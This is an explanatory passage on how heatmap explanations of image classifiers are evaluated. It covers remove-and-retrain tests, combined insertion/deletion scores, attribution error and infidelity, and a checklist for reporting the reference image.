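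If the trouble is that the network has never seen the fill, one can train it on pictures that contain the fill. Hooker and colleagues proposed this in 2019 under the name ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test picture.
2. In each picture, replace a fixed share of the most relevant pixels with a mean value.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures.
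4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test pictures, and compare it with the accuracy after removing the same share of pixels at random.

The more accuracy falls compared with random removal, the better the heatmaps found useful information. In the reverse version, KAR ("keep and retrain"), only the most relevant pixels remain, and the new network should stay accurate if the heatmaps are good. The new network can learn to ignore the fill, so a drop in accuracy is less likely to come from unfamiliar grey patches. Sarpong and Commey therefore consider this one of the more defensible tests.

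It takes a lot of computation, though, because comparing 15 methods at five shares would require training 75 networks, even without repetitions. Kim and colleagues used it only on CIFAR-10, where removing half the pixels according to their spectral heatmaps reduced accuracy to about 30 percent, the lowest of the methods they compared.

ROAR also evaluates a different network from the one the heatmaps explain. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* gives the example of two features that carry the same information. If the original model uses only the first, a correct explanation marks only the first. But a new model trained without that feature can use the second and lose no accuracy, which makes the correct explanation look worthless.

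The same can happen to the neuron in the running example. Suppose pixel 1 is always twice as bright as pixel 2 in the training data. Blacking out pixel 1 reduces the original neuron's score from 2 to 0. A retrained neuron can ignore pixel 1 and give pixel 2 a slope of 4 instead of 2. For the picture (2, 1, 1) it then computes 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, the same as the original score. ROAR would measure no loss from removing pixel 1, even though the heatmap (2, 0, 0) attributes the whole score to it. This is not rare, because neighbouring pixels in photographs often carry much of the same information.

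The outline of the filled area can also reveal the class, as with the bird-shaped patch mentioned earlier, and a retrained network can learn to use this clue.

### Subtracting one test from the other

A cheaper repair is to combine the two curves. Blücher and colleagues found that the rankings of six methods changed with the fill, and proposed the symmetric relevance gain. They remove the least relevant pixels first, then the most relevant pixels first, and subtract the second result from the first. Removing the least relevant pixels first visits nearly the same images as restoring the most relevant ones first, so Picard and colleagues write the measure as

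$$\text{SRG} = \text{Insertion} - \text{Deletion}.$$

Kim and colleagues use the same kind of difference as their score. They argue that the subtraction cancels distortions caused by altering the pictures. It does cancel a distortion that affects both curves equally, such as a fill that lowers every score by the same amount. But a fill's effect can also depend on which pixels it covers, and the subtraction doesn't cancel that variation.

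For the three heatmaps tested earlier, the insertion totals are 6, 3 and 2 with a black fill and 6, 9 and 10 with a white one. Subtracting the deletion totals gives:

| Heatmap's reference | Difference, black fill | Difference, white fill |
|---|---|---|
| Dark grey, 0.5 | 6 | −3 |
| The picture's mean, 1.33 | 2 | 3 |
| White, 2 | −2 | 5 |

The ranking still reverses, although according to Picard and colleagues, Blücher and colleagues found some stability with their own methods and fills. When Picard and colleagues repeated the test with 12 methods and 10 fills, the combined measure was as unstable as deletion and insertion. They attribute the difference to Blücher and colleagues' fills, which removed relatively little information. The combined measure may therefore be reliable for mild fills, but these leave behind some of the evidence that the test is supposed to remove.

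### Checking the sum instead

Cui and Fan would give up removal tests altogether. They compare such tests to asking what a father contributed to the birth of a child. Without him there would be no child, so a removal test gives him all the credit, but it would give the mother all the credit for the same reason. Likewise, when the fill is black, a removal test gives all the credit to pixel 1 of the neuron and also all the credit to pixel 2.

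Their alternative is the attribution error, the gap between the sum of the relevances and the score difference. The same gap shows when integrated gradients needs more steps. They tested this on 1,194 photographs with the object detector DETR. For class probabilities, the average error was 0.98 for ODAM, 0.27 for integrated gradients on the same layer's features, and 0.03 for integrated gradients on features closer to the output. They admit that comparing their method with ODAM is not strictly valid, because the two use different references.

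The attribution error can't help anyone choose a reference, because it is calculated for a reference that has already been chosen. All twelve heatmaps at the start of this section have an error of zero, and so does the useless even split, (0.67, 0.67, 0.67).

A stricter check uses many changes to the picture instead of one. Sarpong and Commey describe a measure called infidelity:

$$\mathbb{E}_I\Big[\Big(\sum_p I_p\,\phi_p - \big(f(x) - f(x - I)\big)\Big)^2\Big].$$

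Here $I$ is a change to the picture and $\phi_p$ is the slope the explanation assigns to pixel $p$. The sum is the change in score the explanation predicts, and the second part is the actual change. If $I$ is always the difference between the picture and one reference, infidelity is the square of the attribution error.

A test that uses several changes to the picture can detect more mistakes, but someone has to choose the changes. An explanation made of the neuron's slopes at the picture, (1, 2, −1), correctly predicts that turning all pixels white raises the score by 1. It also predicts that turning them all black lowers the score by 3, but the actual drop is 2. The explanation's infidelity therefore depends on how often the test uses each change.

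Comparing heatmaps with hand-drawn boxes doesn't need a fill. But Cui and Fan point out that this assumes the network recognises objects the way people do. If the network relies on the background, a correct heatmap will score badly. Sarpong and Commey recommend using several different measures and reporting where their results differ, citing work by Tomsett and colleagues in which a method that ranked highest on one measure often ranked last on another.

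### Reporting the reference

If no test can choose the reference, researchers can at least state which one they used. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist of ten items for studies that use heatmaps or similar explanations:

| Part of the study | What to report |
|---|---|
| The question | the model and the explained output; what counts as a feature and how the heatmap was processed for display; the reference |
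| The method | how features are removed; the path or sampling scheme; the mathematical properties the method satisfies; the number of steps or samples and the remaining error |
| The evidence | a randomisation check; a measure of faithfulness and one of stability; known weaknesses in this setting |

A study needs to describe its reference image precisely. The shift test showed that "zero" is not enough unless the study also states how the program scales the pixels. For a blurred reference, the study also needs to state the strength of the blur. For references drawn from data, Sarpong and Commey ask for both the distribution and the number of samples.

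Sarpong and Commey count dependence on the reference as a failure only when researchers don't state the reference or present one heatmap as the only correct one. The same reasoning applies when methods disagree. They cite a study in which Krishna and colleagues compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. They advise against treating such a disagreement as a fault before checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and reference, and have run for enough steps.

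The checklist doesn't explicitly include the fill used in the insertion test, although Sarpong and Commey explain elsewhere that the insertion score depends strongly on it. One of the checklist's worked examples describes integrated gradients on a ResNet-50, with a blurred reference 30 pixels wide and 200 steps along the path, and reports an insertion score of 0.74 without naming the fill. Another researcher could reproduce that heatmap but not the score.

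Readers of a complete report also can't tell how many references someone tried before choosing one, and the report can't settle which reference should be the default. Sarpong and Commey write that a zero reference is almost always wrong for images and prefer a blurred or mean image, while Cui and Fan recommend zero as the closest match to how people and networks perceive pictures. The ImageNet figures from Kim and colleagues could support either side, because zero was the worst of the three references for the straight path and the best for the spectral one.
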